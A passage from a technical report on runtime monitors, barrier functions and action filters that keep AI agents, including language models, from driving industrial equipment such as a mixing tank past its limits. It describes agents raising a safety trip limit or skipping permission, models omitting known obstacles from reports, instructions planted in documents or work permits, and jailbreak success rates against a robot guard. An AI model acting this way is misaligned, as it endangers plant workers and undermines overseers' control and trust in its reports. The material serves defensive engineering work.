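*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates more of the work. Its software generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training, with the option of assuming a worst-case adversary. Users don't have to write or inspect the model, which is reasonable when the software can get the world's rules from the simulator. A real tank has no simulator that defines its behavior, so engineers would have to write the model and check it against measurements.

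### Barrier functions

The shield above chooses between two valve positions, whereas heater power can take any value from 0 to 100%. Control barrier functions suit continuous quantities like this. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. For the tank, the obvious choice is h = 90 − T, the number of degrees left. The filter permits only commands for which

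dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h is allowed to fall quickly far from the limit but must not fall at the limit.

A version in time steps is easier to follow. Suppose h may shrink by at most a quarter per step:

h(next) ≥ ¾ · h(now)

At 86 °C, h is 4, so it may shrink by 1 and the tank may reach at most 87 °C in the next step. After that, the tank may reach at most 87.75 °C and then about 88.3 °C. After n steps, the margin h is still at least 4 · (¾)ⁿ, which never reaches zero.

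If a command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does. Suppose for now that the element stores no heat and that full power warms the tank by 2 °C per step. At 86 °C, the filter would reduce a request for full power to 50%. Below 82 °C it would never intervene, because a quarter of the margin would be more than 2 °C.

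When the element stores heat, h = 90 − T no longer works. A tank at 86 °C with a fully heated element will reach 92 °C whatever the filter does, so no command meets the condition for long. Ames and colleagues deal with this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, which for the tank is switching the heater off, and defining h as the smallest margin the plant would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For the tank, h = 90 − T − R, where R is the temperature rise still to come after the heater is switched off. At full power R is 6, so h = 84 − T, which is zero at 84 °C, the trip limit worked out earlier.

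Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a related method on a modified F-16. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The share of the backup, λ, depends on the margin:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = exp(−β·h)

λ is close to 0 far from the limit and reaches 1 at the limit. The constant β sets how late the filter takes over. In five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The team reports success at all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and outside the forbidden airspace.

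The filter kept the commanded acceleration below 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded that limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to an overly simple model of the aircraft's actuators and suggest a wider margin or a better model. The tank would have the same problem if a monitor limited the setpoint to 90 °C without accounting for the stored heat. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between pilot and filter. These flights are good evidence that such a filter can work on real equipment against someone trying to defeat it. However, a pilot pushing on a stick for a few minutes is easier to guard against than software that can try many combinations of commands over months.

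### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a plan at every step instead of using a formula for h. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve this problem, where u is the controller's proposed command and u₀ is the first command of an N-step plan:

minimise |u − u₀|, such that the plan respects every limit and ends in a known safe region

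If the proposed command can begin such a plan, u₀ equals u and the command passes unchanged. If it can't, the filter sends the closest command that can. If no command can begin such a plan, the filter follows the rest of its previous plan. If it reaches the end of that plan, it hands over to a controller that can keep the plant in the safe region.

The guarantee therefore needs a good model and a region that the plant can stay in. For the tank, that region could be any temperature up to 90 °C with the heater off and the element cold. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for uncertain models, which plans within tighter limits so that the plant stays within the real limits with a chosen probability. They illustrate it on a simulated pendulum.

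Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor errors in the plant model can make such a filter fail. They proposed a second planning problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and guides the plant back to states where the original filter works. This bounds how long a violation lasts but doesn't prevent it. They demonstrated the method only on numerical examples.

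### One command under five monitors

The designs respond differently to the same request. Suppose the tank is at 83 °C after a period at full power, heat left in the element will raise it another 6 °C, and the agent requests another minute at full power. Without a monitor, the tank would reach at least 91 °C. The table assumes that the heater stays off after that minute.

| Monitor | What the heater does | Peak temperature |
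|---|---|---|
| Trip at 84 °C, checked continuously | Full power for half a minute, then off | 90 °C |
| Black-Box Simplex, checked once a minute | Off | 89 °C |
| Shield that chooses between full power and off each minute | Off | 89 °C |
| Barrier filter that allows a quarter of the margin per minute | 12.5% power | 89.25 °C |
| Predictive filter | 50% power | 90 °C |

All five monitors are sound as long as the model is right, but those that interfere less depend more on its accuracy. The trip and the predictive filter allow the agent the most heat because they use the whole margin. If the element held 7 °C of heat instead of 6, these two would let the tank reach 91 °C. The barrier filter would let it reach 90.25 °C, and the other two would only just hold it at 90 °C.

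### When the plant differs from the model

The agent may put the plant into a state that the plant model doesn't describe. Suppose engineers measured the 6 °C rise from stored heat with the tank full. The same heat warms a half-full tank by about 12 °C, so a trip at 84 °C would let it reach 96 °C. A PLC program that always fills the tank before heating it would never create this situation, so the engineers may have ignored it. An agent that controls both the valve and the heater could heat a half-full tank at any time. The monitor then needs a trip limit of 78 °C, or a rule that calculates the limit from the tank level.

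Equipment also changes with age and repair. Scale on a heating element makes it run hotter and store more heat, and a technician may fit a more powerful replacement. These changes affect every controller, but engineers have less reason to assume the plant will stay in the conditions they tested when the controller is a general-purpose model.

Some plants have no safe state that is easy to reach. A monitor can make a tank of warm water safe by switching off the heater. In a reactor whose contents produce heat, it may also have to keep the cooling running, which is harder than cutting a power supply. Mehmood and colleagues faced this problem with their aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, so they chose flying in separate circles as the initial safe plan.

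### Sensors and time

No monitor can respond to a temperature that its sensors don't show. Plants often fit three sensors and use the middle reading, so that one faulty sensor can't hide a high temperature. This doesn't help if all three sit in the same cool corner of the tank, or if someone has miscalibrated them all.

The monitor also has to get its readings without their passing through the system it guards against. A monitor that used readings from a drifting sensor after Honeywell's Experion Cognition had corrected them, for example, would depend on that software.

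Time is rarely a problem for a simple trip, because the tank takes minutes to warm up, but it matters more for monitors that simulate the plant. Mehmood and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds to check a plan for seven simulated robots. Their F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, and the aircraft took nearly two minutes to cross the circle. If a check takes too long, the module follows its stored plan, which keeps the aircraft safe but takes control away from the advanced controller until the checks catch up.

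A language model's own slowness does less harm. Du and Chan treat a slow reply as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the last setpoint stays in effect. That setpoint may be out of date, but a monitor that reads the plant directly doesn't have to wait for the model.

### Access to the monitor

An agent that can change the trip limit can remove the protection without attacking anything. Suppose the operator asks it to look into frequent shutdowns. It finds a trip limit of 84 °C on a tank rated for 90 °C, takes this for a mistake, and raises the limit to 90 °C. The SIS then trips at 90 °C, as programmed, and the tank reaches 96 °C. Any proof about the monitor still holds, but for the old limit.

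Engineers therefore have to keep the trip limits, the bypass switches and the monitor's program out of the agent's reach. A separate processor, a key switch and a network with no path from the agent all help. A system described as separate may still be reachable, and the Triton attackers got as far as reprogramming a plant's safety instrumented system (SIS). An agent that can't write to the SIS may still be able to issue a work order asking a technician to raise a trip limit, and the protection then depends on how carefully people review the change.

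An agent can also weaken a monitor by using it too often. Suppose the SIS develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average, and engineers test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about half a year, so the SIS is out of action 0.1% of the time. If the tank needs the SIS once every ten years, the SIS will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the agent drives the tank to the trip limit every day, almost every hidden fault will lead to an overheated tank before the next test, so the tank will overheat about once in 500 years, or 20 times as often. Engineers can deal with this by giving the agent its own lower limit, enforced in the PLC, and by investigating every trip of the SIS as an incident.

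### Harm that the monitor doesn't measure

A monitor on level and temperature protects only against overflow and overheating. The agent could keep a finished batch at 60 °C until it spoils, or switch the heater on and off until its contacts wear out, without coming near either limit. Rules such as a timer or a limit on switching can prevent these problems, but the rules come from the hazard analysis, so a monitor can't make up for a hazard that the team missed.

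Schneider shows that several monitors that only stop things will together enforce all of their rules, so adding rules to such monitors is straightforward. Monitors that also issue commands can conflict. For example, one might open the inlet to cool an overheating tank while another shuts it because the level has reached 95%. Singletary and colleagues avoided such conflicts on their aircraft by combining the limits into a single function that takes the smallest margin, and by designing one backup manoeuvre to respect them all. For a tank that is both full and too hot, the equivalent would be to shut the inlet and cut the heater's power.

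The monitor would also not stop the planted instruction to heat the tank to 88 °C, because it has to allow that temperature for some products. A lower limit for the current product would stop the instruction, but the monitor would then need to get the product's identity from a source that the agent could not change.

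## What a check must know before it can judge a command

The command "switch the heater on" is safe when the mixing tank is at 40 °C and unsafe when it is at 92 °C. A check that reads only the command will give the same answer at both temperatures, so it will be wrong at one of them. Runtime monitors avoid this problem because they read the plant's sensors. Some safeguards built for language models read only text, and operators who place one between an agent and a PLC need to know which commands the safeguard can judge.

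### One command, two correct answers

Taukoor and colleagues define the problem exactly. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer, allow or deny, for a command c in machine state s. Safety is text-identifiable if the correct answer never depends on the state:

σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂) for every command c and any two states s₁ and s₂

A check can judge some commands without knowing the tank's state. Given the tank's permitted range, a setpoint of 500 °C is wrong in every state. But the definition fails if even one command is right in some states and wrong in others, as are the heater command and "open the inlet valve".

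The proof that no text-only check can handle such a command is short. Take a command and two states that require opposite answers. The check receives the same text both times and gives the same answer, so it is wrong once. Answering at random doesn't help. If the check allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one. On average it gets

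q + (1 − q) = 1

of the two cases right, and the chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than a quarter.

A more capable model would face the same limit, because it would receive the same text. A text-only check could prevent harm by denying every command that is unsafe in at least one state, but then the heater would never come on. An operator could write the state into the command, as in "the tank is at 40 °C, so switch the heater on". The check would then have a temperature but no way to confirm it, and an attacker could plant the same sentence in a document.

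How much information a check needs about the current state of the plant depends on how the command is worded. Judging "Hold the tank at 60 °C" depends less on the current temperature than judging "Turn on the heater", because the control loop reads the thermometer itself and keeps the heater off if the tank is already at 92 °C. Whether 60 °C is the right target still depends on what is in the tank.

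### Fifteen pairs

Taukoor and colleagues turned the proof into a test they call an answerability audit. The evaluator records what information a model receives, then gives it the same command in two states that require opposite answers. The model scores a point only if it gets both right. The researchers wrote 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differ in a single value, such as the tank's temperature or whether a light curtain is clear. Adding 20 unpaired cases brought the total to 50. The correct answer was to deny the command in 33 cases and approve it in 17.

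Four models with downloadable weights judged every case first from the command alone, then with the machine's rules added, and finally with both the rules and the machine state. The researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
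| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without state were luck, since the models that produced them gave varying answers to identical prompts. Rules alone did help with commands to set a value outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B denied 32 of 35 such commands with the rules in its prompt, up from eight without them.

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied all 50 cases and got 33 right (66%), while Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and got 17 right (34%). The 32-point gap exists only because the researchers included more unsafe cases than safe ones. If they had reversed that balance, Mistral 7B would have led by the same margin. Neither model could distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, and neither scored any pairs.

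Supplying the state makes a correct answer possible but doesn't guarantee one. Mistral 7B probably made some use of the state values, although it got only four pairs right and coin tosses would average 3.75. It never got a pair backwards, which coin tosses would do as often as they got one right. When the researchers exchanged the two states in each pair, it again reversed its answers correctly in four pairs. Llama 3.1 8B denied 94% of cases even with the state supplied.

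The scores are weak evidence of how the models a plant could use in late 2026 would perform. All four models tested are small and old, and 15 pairs is a small sample. The researchers wrote the commands themselves, along with the rules for two of the three systems, and sent no command to real or simulated equipment. A newer model would probably score higher when given the state, but the proof rules out any improvement without it.

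A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. The same rules had determined the correct answers, so this shows only that the inputs were sufficient, not that the rules would keep a machine safe. Fixed code is the obvious choice for a rule that fits on one line, and the tank's heater interlock is already such a check. A further check is worth adding for what the interlocks don't cover, such as whether the agent is allowed to make the change and whether anyone has followed the procedure.

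### Five gates

ADMITBench, the framework from Misra and colleagues for evaluating industrial language models, sets out what such a check needs. The model has to submit an action record, which gives its proposed action, its diagnosis, the evidence it relied on, the checks it made, and how to undo the action if it goes wrong. Fixed code compares the record with a profile of the plant that engineers have written. There are five pass-or-fail gates:

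| Gate | What it tests | A proposal for the tank that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record | The record is complete and refers to things in the plant's profile | Switch on a second heater that doesn't exist |
| T1: evidence | The evidence is available, current and from a trusted source | Heat the tank, based on an hour-old temperature |
| T2: hazard | The record deals with the hazard that matters for this decision | Heat a nearly empty tank without considering that the heater may be uncovered |
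| T3: authority and procedure | This agent may take this action now, and has completed the required steps | Raise the setpoint before the operator has confirmed the product |
| T4: consequence | The plant would stay within its limits for a stated time | Run the heater at full power for another minute when the tank is at 83 °C and the element is hot |

The length of time in T4 matters because the tank would still be below 90 °C at the end of that minute and would pass the limit only afterwards. The plant profile or the evaluator's settings therefore fix how far ahead the check extends, so the model can't set a period that ends before the problem occurs.

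Only a proposal that passes all five gates gets an overall score:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

The terms s₁ to s₄ rate the quality of the proposal at gates T1 to T4, and s₅ rates its usefulness, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a proposal is perfect except that the agent has no authority to make it, so s₃ is 0. The formula alone would give it 0.80, more than an acceptable proposal with 0.75 on every term. ADMITBench leaves the unauthorised proposal unscored, which keeps it out of the ranking. Having strong evidence, having permission and keeping the tank below 90 °C are separate requirements, so meeting one can't make up for failing another.

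When a plant is already in trouble, refusing a useful action can be as bad as allowing a harmful one. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested the gates on a simulated reactor and distillation column in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if nobody intervened. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without the gates, five with T0 to T3, and six with all five gates. In a second set-up, where models made fewer decisions, T0 to T3 reduced stops from 13 to seven for the smallest model but raised them from seven to eight for Qwen3 8B. Many refusals were for faults in the record, such as a missing procedure step. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. Filling in the record may also have improved the models' proposals before any gate acted.

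In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted 20 proposals they had designed to be inadmissible. The gates blocked 12, of which four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps in a procedure. The other eight got through. That is a poor result for a check a plant would rely on, though a sample of 20 prepared proposals can't give a general failure rate.

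ADMITBench is an evaluation framework, and its results don't prove that a model is safe to use. Its first release has two plant profiles, one for a stirred-tank reactor and one for a distillation column, both from the same project. The gates give the same verdict each time for the same record and settings, but whether that verdict is right depends on how accurate and complete the profile is. If the engineers left out of the profile the rule that the heater must stay covered, a proposal to run it dry could pass.

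### Right diagnosis, wrong action

Misra and colleagues evaluate the action separately from the diagnosis because a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose an action that makes things worse. Suppose the tank's agent correctly finds that a thermometer in the SIS reads 3 °C high, and proposes raising the trip limit by 3 °C to compensate. If a technician then repairs the thermometer, the trip limit will be 3 °C too high. The agent should have reported the fault and left the limit unchanged.

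An agent can also propose a sound action when its diagnosis is incomplete. For example, if it can't tell whether the thermometer or the heater is faulty, it may propose switching the heater off and sending for a technician. ADMITBench counts verifying, holding and escalating to a person as valid actions, so a model doesn't lose marks for declining to intervene when the evidence is poor. In one case from the distillation profile, the agent lacks the authority to act directly and passes only if it escalates.

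Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a leak in a drum of condensed liquid. With no check on its actions, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The control loop then drained the drum faster to reach the new target, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes instead of about 46. The simulator accepted the command because it was well formed and within the permitted range. A check that simulated the outcome instead reduced the plant's throughput and adjusted the column's temperature, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

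More information did not reliably fix such errors. In follow-up trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed pumping more liquid out of the draining drum, even though their prompts described the control loops and gave the amount of liquid left. GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios when Vyas and Mercangöz tested diagnosis separately, but that test alone would not have revealed the problem with the drum.

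### Could the model ask?

A capable model could notice that it doesn't know the temperature and ask for it. This is consistent with the proof, because a model that has the answer is no longer judging the command from text alone. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for a reply before consequential decisions. A model that always did this would meet the objection's main requirement.

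Slightly older models often fell short in tests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The agent should go ahead in one version of each task, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, as in the test by Taukoor and colleagues. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of problem, with an average of 28%. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, much as an agent controlling the tank would fail if it read 92 °C and still switched the heater on.

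A model may also ask for too little information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that models recognised that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, their guesses of the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking before they had enough. Switching on the tank's heater safely requires knowing the temperature, the level and the heat already stored in the element. A model that asked only for the temperature could run the heater dry.

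A more capable model won't necessarily ask for permission or clarification. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release partly because the model sometimes carried on without asking permission. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. One such obstacle might be a reading that the agent couldn't obtain. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often agents asked for clarification varied substantially with the software that ran them.

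A plant can avoid depending on the model's judgement here. Fixed code can attach the current temperature, level and heater power to every proposed command and refuse any command with a missing reading. The model's questions are then most useful for facts that no sensor supplies, such as whether somebody is cleaning the tank.

### False and outdated readings

These checks assume the readings are true. Taukoor and colleagues gave their models complete, current and clearly named values, and did not test stale or noisy ones. If the thermometer shows 40 °C when the tank is at 92 °C, even a perfect check will approve the heater command.

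One of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated shows how a check can miss a dangerous pressure because the sensor reading looks normal. A pressure sensor on the reactor reads 1.2 bar too low. The control loop keeps that reading near 3.0 bar, so the true pressure rises towards 4.2 bar. An interlock acts at 4.0 bar, but only because the simulator gives the interlocks the true pressure, whereas real interlocks have to rely on sensors. A check that used the control loop's sensor would read 2.8 bar at that moment and find nothing wrong.

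Comparing sensors can expose a false reading. In a separate test of this fault, statistical software that compared 42 measurements and controller outputs raised an alarm within a minute, because the pressure reading no longer fitted the rest. An error of 40% is easy to notice, but a slow drift is harder, and the agents watching RISE's simulated timber dryer missed one.

The comparison fails if the two readings have a common source. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, warn that measurements may agree because they share an instrument or because one is calculated from the other. If the tank's thermometer is wrong, an hourly average of its readings will be wrong too. Zong and colleagues use a language model to work out from the plant's documents what each measurement means, and then correct doubtful values against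 independent ones. This reduced the average error of industrial predictions by 30.7% on real test data and by 80.3% on data they had deliberately corrupted. They did not test the method on decisions about commands.

Misra and colleagues add that a check should trust a value based on its source, not on the model's claim that it is reliable. In the version that Vyas and Mercangöz built, trusted software records the plant's measurements, and the model's diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. An agent therefore can't justify switching on the heater by claiming the thermometer is wrong.

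An accurate reading also goes out of date. At full power the tank warms by 2 °C a minute, so a tank that read 85 °C three minutes ago could now be at 91 °C. A check can allow for this by adding 2 °C for every minute of the reading's age, if the reading has a reliable timestamp. It must also allow for the time the agent takes to decide. In tests by Vyas and Mercangöz, the average decision took between eight seconds and nearly seven minutes, depending on the model and the checks. The tank could warm by more than 13 °C during a decision that took nearly seven minutes. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, so their results don't include this effect.

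The state can change after the check approves a command. If the agent gets approval to heat a full tank and then drains the tank before the heater starts, the approval no longer applies. It is safest to repeat the check at the moment of action. The PLC can do this for the temperature and level limits, because it reads both sensors and sets the heater within the same scan.

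## Filters that screen each action a model proposes

An action filter sits between an agent and the equipment, and accepts, changes or refuses each command before the equipment carries it out. The layer of fixed code at the Korean dry-air plant is one example. A filter acts only when a command arrives. If the tank's agent gets approval to switch the heater on at 40 °C and then proposes nothing more, the tank keeps warming and the filter has nothing to refuse. A runtime monitor would still cut the power, because it reads the temperature even when no command arrives. A plant therefore needs a monitor even if its filter is perfect. The filter adds checks on things the monitor doesn't measure, such as the agent's authority, and it can refuse a bad command long before the plant gets near a limit.

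A content filter examines text instead of commands, looking for signs of an attack or a harmful request. According to Taukoor and colleagues, the wording of a command can reveal a request to bypass a guard or a claim that a manager has approved something, but it cannot show whether the claim is true.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes. A random generator stood in for a manipulated model and sent 500 commands, 421 of them unsafe. A check of format and ranges let all 421 through because every command was well formed. A content filter that searched for four markers let 210 through, missing the attacks in disguised wording and those in a retrieved procedure. An action filter that simulated each command stopped all 421. This result was guaranteed because Rafy had used the same equations to label the commands unsafe.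 The content filter's misses are more informative because they show how an unsafe command can come from text that looks innocent.

### From proposal to verdict

Most action filters follow similar steps. Suppose the tank is 88% full, the inlet valve adds 2 percentage points a minute when open, and the agent proposes opening it for five minutes.

1. Ordinary code turns the model's output into a command from a short, fixed vocabulary. "Open inlet valve, 5 minutes" fits. "Top up the tank" doesn't, so the filter refuses it.
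2. The filter reads the plant's current state from a source that the agent can't change.
3. It applies rules to the command or predicts the result. Here the tank would reach 88 + 5 × 2 = 98%, which is above the limit of 95%.
4. It gives a verdict. It could shorten the opening to three minutes, which would end at 94%, refuse the command and return the reason, or ask the operator.

Rafy writes the test for releasing a command as

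G(x, a) = [a is well formed] · [f(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the current state, a is the command, f is the simulator, and S is the set of states within the limits. Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the filter releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the case to an operator or a separately certified controller. No released command can take the network outside S if every command goes through the filter, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the simulator is exact. Engineers can meet the first two conditions by giving the model no credentials for the equipment, but an exact simulator is much harder to provide.

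Changing a command can be risky. If the filter shortens a five-minute valve opening without telling the agent, the agent may add the other ingredients in proportion to five minutes of liquid. Refusing a command can also be risky because the plant keeps doing what it was doing. If the heater is running at 89 °C and the filter refuses a badly formatted "heater off", the tank gets hotter. The tank's filter should therefore accept "heater off" under almost any conditions.

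The filter also has to return its verdict before the action is carried out. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, notes that some interventions come too late to prevent execution. A late verdict matters more for adding an ingredient than for switching on a heater, because nobody can take the ingredient out again.

Rafy's filter records every decision in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

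hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

where rₜ is the record of decision t and H is the hash formula. Changing an old "refuse" to "allow" would change every later hash. Investigators can then compare the latest hash with a trusted copy.

Engineers used such filters before language models. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how neural networks ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded the low-confidence ones. It checked the rest against constraints set by the operators, and the local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant returned to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy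 savings, though they still averaged about 30%. The operators could write the constraints by hand because the actions all concerned one cooling system that they knew well. Writing constraints by hand is harder for an agent with a wider range of actions.

### Written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such constraints. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. A rule for the mixing tank might read:

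```
rule @no_late_filling
trigger open_inlet_valve
check level_above(90)
enforce stop
end
```

When a filter rejects an action, the system can stop the task, ask a person, carry out an action chosen in advance, or have the language model reconsider. Reconsidering can produce a better proposal, but a plant should check the new proposal against the same rules. Otherwise the model that the filter is there to check would make the final decision.

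Wang and colleagues tested the language on simulated household robots, among other agents. Without rules, the robots carried out 15% to 79% of the hazardous instructions in each of nine categories, such as fire and breakage, and none in a tenth. With rules, they carried out no hazardous instructions, and their completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. It permitted pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it also blocked pouring water onto objects that nobody had thought to forbid. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

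The researchers wrote the rules after reading the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. The result of zero therefore shows that rules can protect against known hazards, but not that they would catch a hazard nobody had described. Hazard analysis is also limited to the hazards people have identified.

Such rules can create a lot of work for people. In a test with programming agents, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agents planned to run in response to risky instructions. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them (about one in six) harmless, and let them run. These included all 24 programs flagged for loading stored data unsafely. An operator who got that many false alarms might start approving requests without reading them.

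### Rules that a model derives from the surroundings

Some hazards depend on circumstances that a rule's author can't list. For example, a robot may safely enter a corridor until somebody blocks an emergency exit there. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to adapt general rules to such circumstances. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with three rules written by people: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

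The second model receives these rules, a description of the robot's commands, and a map of nearby places and objects. It reasons step by step and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter room 3". Fixed code then compares the robot's plan with the constraints. The robot carries out the plan if it complies; otherwise, the code replaces it with one that does.

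For the tank, a general rule might forbid heating a vessel that someone is working on. If the plant's list of open work permits showed a technician cleaning the tank, the second model would write the rule "never switch on this heater", and the fixed code would enforce that rule until the permit closed.

Ravichandran and colleagues attacked the robot with prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The share of attacks that produced a harmful plan fell from 92.3% without RoboGuard to 2.3% with it. When the attacker had full access to the guard's internal state and could adapt the prompts, the share was 5.2%. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks, but that test used only 35 harmful requests, and its settings were easier than the simulated ones.

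A failure rate of 2.3% would be too high to rely on against a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, 30 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

The researchers prove that the fixed code always enforces the constraints it receives, so the remaining failures come from constraints that the model omitted or got wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to 12.8%, and adding more randomness to its replies then raised it to 25.7%.

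The second model never receives the user's request, so an attacker can't address it directly. But it does read the map, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures. Work permits may contain free text written by contractors, who could insert an instruction there. The plant would have to reduce each permit to fixed fields, such as the vessel's number and the closing time, before passing it to the model.

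Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model only during design. The model interprets a machinery safety standard and drafts a condition for a robot working near people, which engineers then verify:

d ≥ v·T + 1.5·b

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T is the delay between the camera image and the safety signal, and b is the robot's braking distance. Two small computers check the condition independently while the robot works. The delay averaged 35–40 milliseconds, and the longest measured was 58 milliseconds.

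A hand calculation shows that the condition can let a robot and a person collide before the robot has stopped. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 m, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The formula requires a gap of 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.2, or about 0.45 m. But the person covers another 0.64 m while the robot brakes, so the gap would have to be about 1 m for the robot to stop before they meet.

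An engineer can correct this before anyone switches the robot on, which is the main advantage of using the model at the design stage. The researchers did not measure how often the model's drafts are right and do not claim their system is certified. They tested this function's speed and its response to hardware faults, but did not measure how often the camera software, itself a neural network, failed to notice a person.

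### Predicted consequences

A simulator can check combinations of settings that no written rule covers, but its results are only as accurate as its description of the plant. To measure how quickly the results get worse when that description is wrong, Rafy changed the simulated network while the filter kept its original network model.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands released when load readings were wrong by up to this much | Unsafe commands released when real line limits were lower by this much |
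|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the load readings went in both directions and partly cancelled out, but the errors in the line limits all made the limits too high, so the filter approved flows that the real lines couldn't carry. Similarly, if a repair left the tank's lining safe only up to 80 °C and the filter still used the old limit of 90 °C, the filter would approve every command that left the tank between 80 and 90 °C.

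Engineers can lower the filter's limits to allow for such errors, but the filter will then refuse more safe commands. Rafy's test covered single commands on a small network and used simplified equations that leave out voltage, so the percentages may not apply to a real grid.

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, replace the simulator with a learned forecaster. They used recorded data from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant, and added simulated attacks that raised a tank's level. TimesFM, a Google model trained to continue many kinds of time series, forecasts the level. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate μ and a duration δ. A fixed formula then adjusts the forecast:

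new level at step t = forecast level + μ · min(t + 1, δ)

Since μ is negative, draining 20 mm per step for five steps lowers all later forecasts by 100 mm. The system chooses the proposal with the lowest peak, or does nothing if no proposal improves on the forecast. A cycle takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for most tanks.

Gopali and colleagues report that the system prevented a breach of the limit in five of 15 trials. With two smaller forecasters in place of TimesFM, known as LSTM and TCN, it prevented four and two. These counts are hard to compare because each forecaster also decided whether there was a breach to prevent:

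| Forecaster | Trials with a forecast breach | Breaches counted as prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

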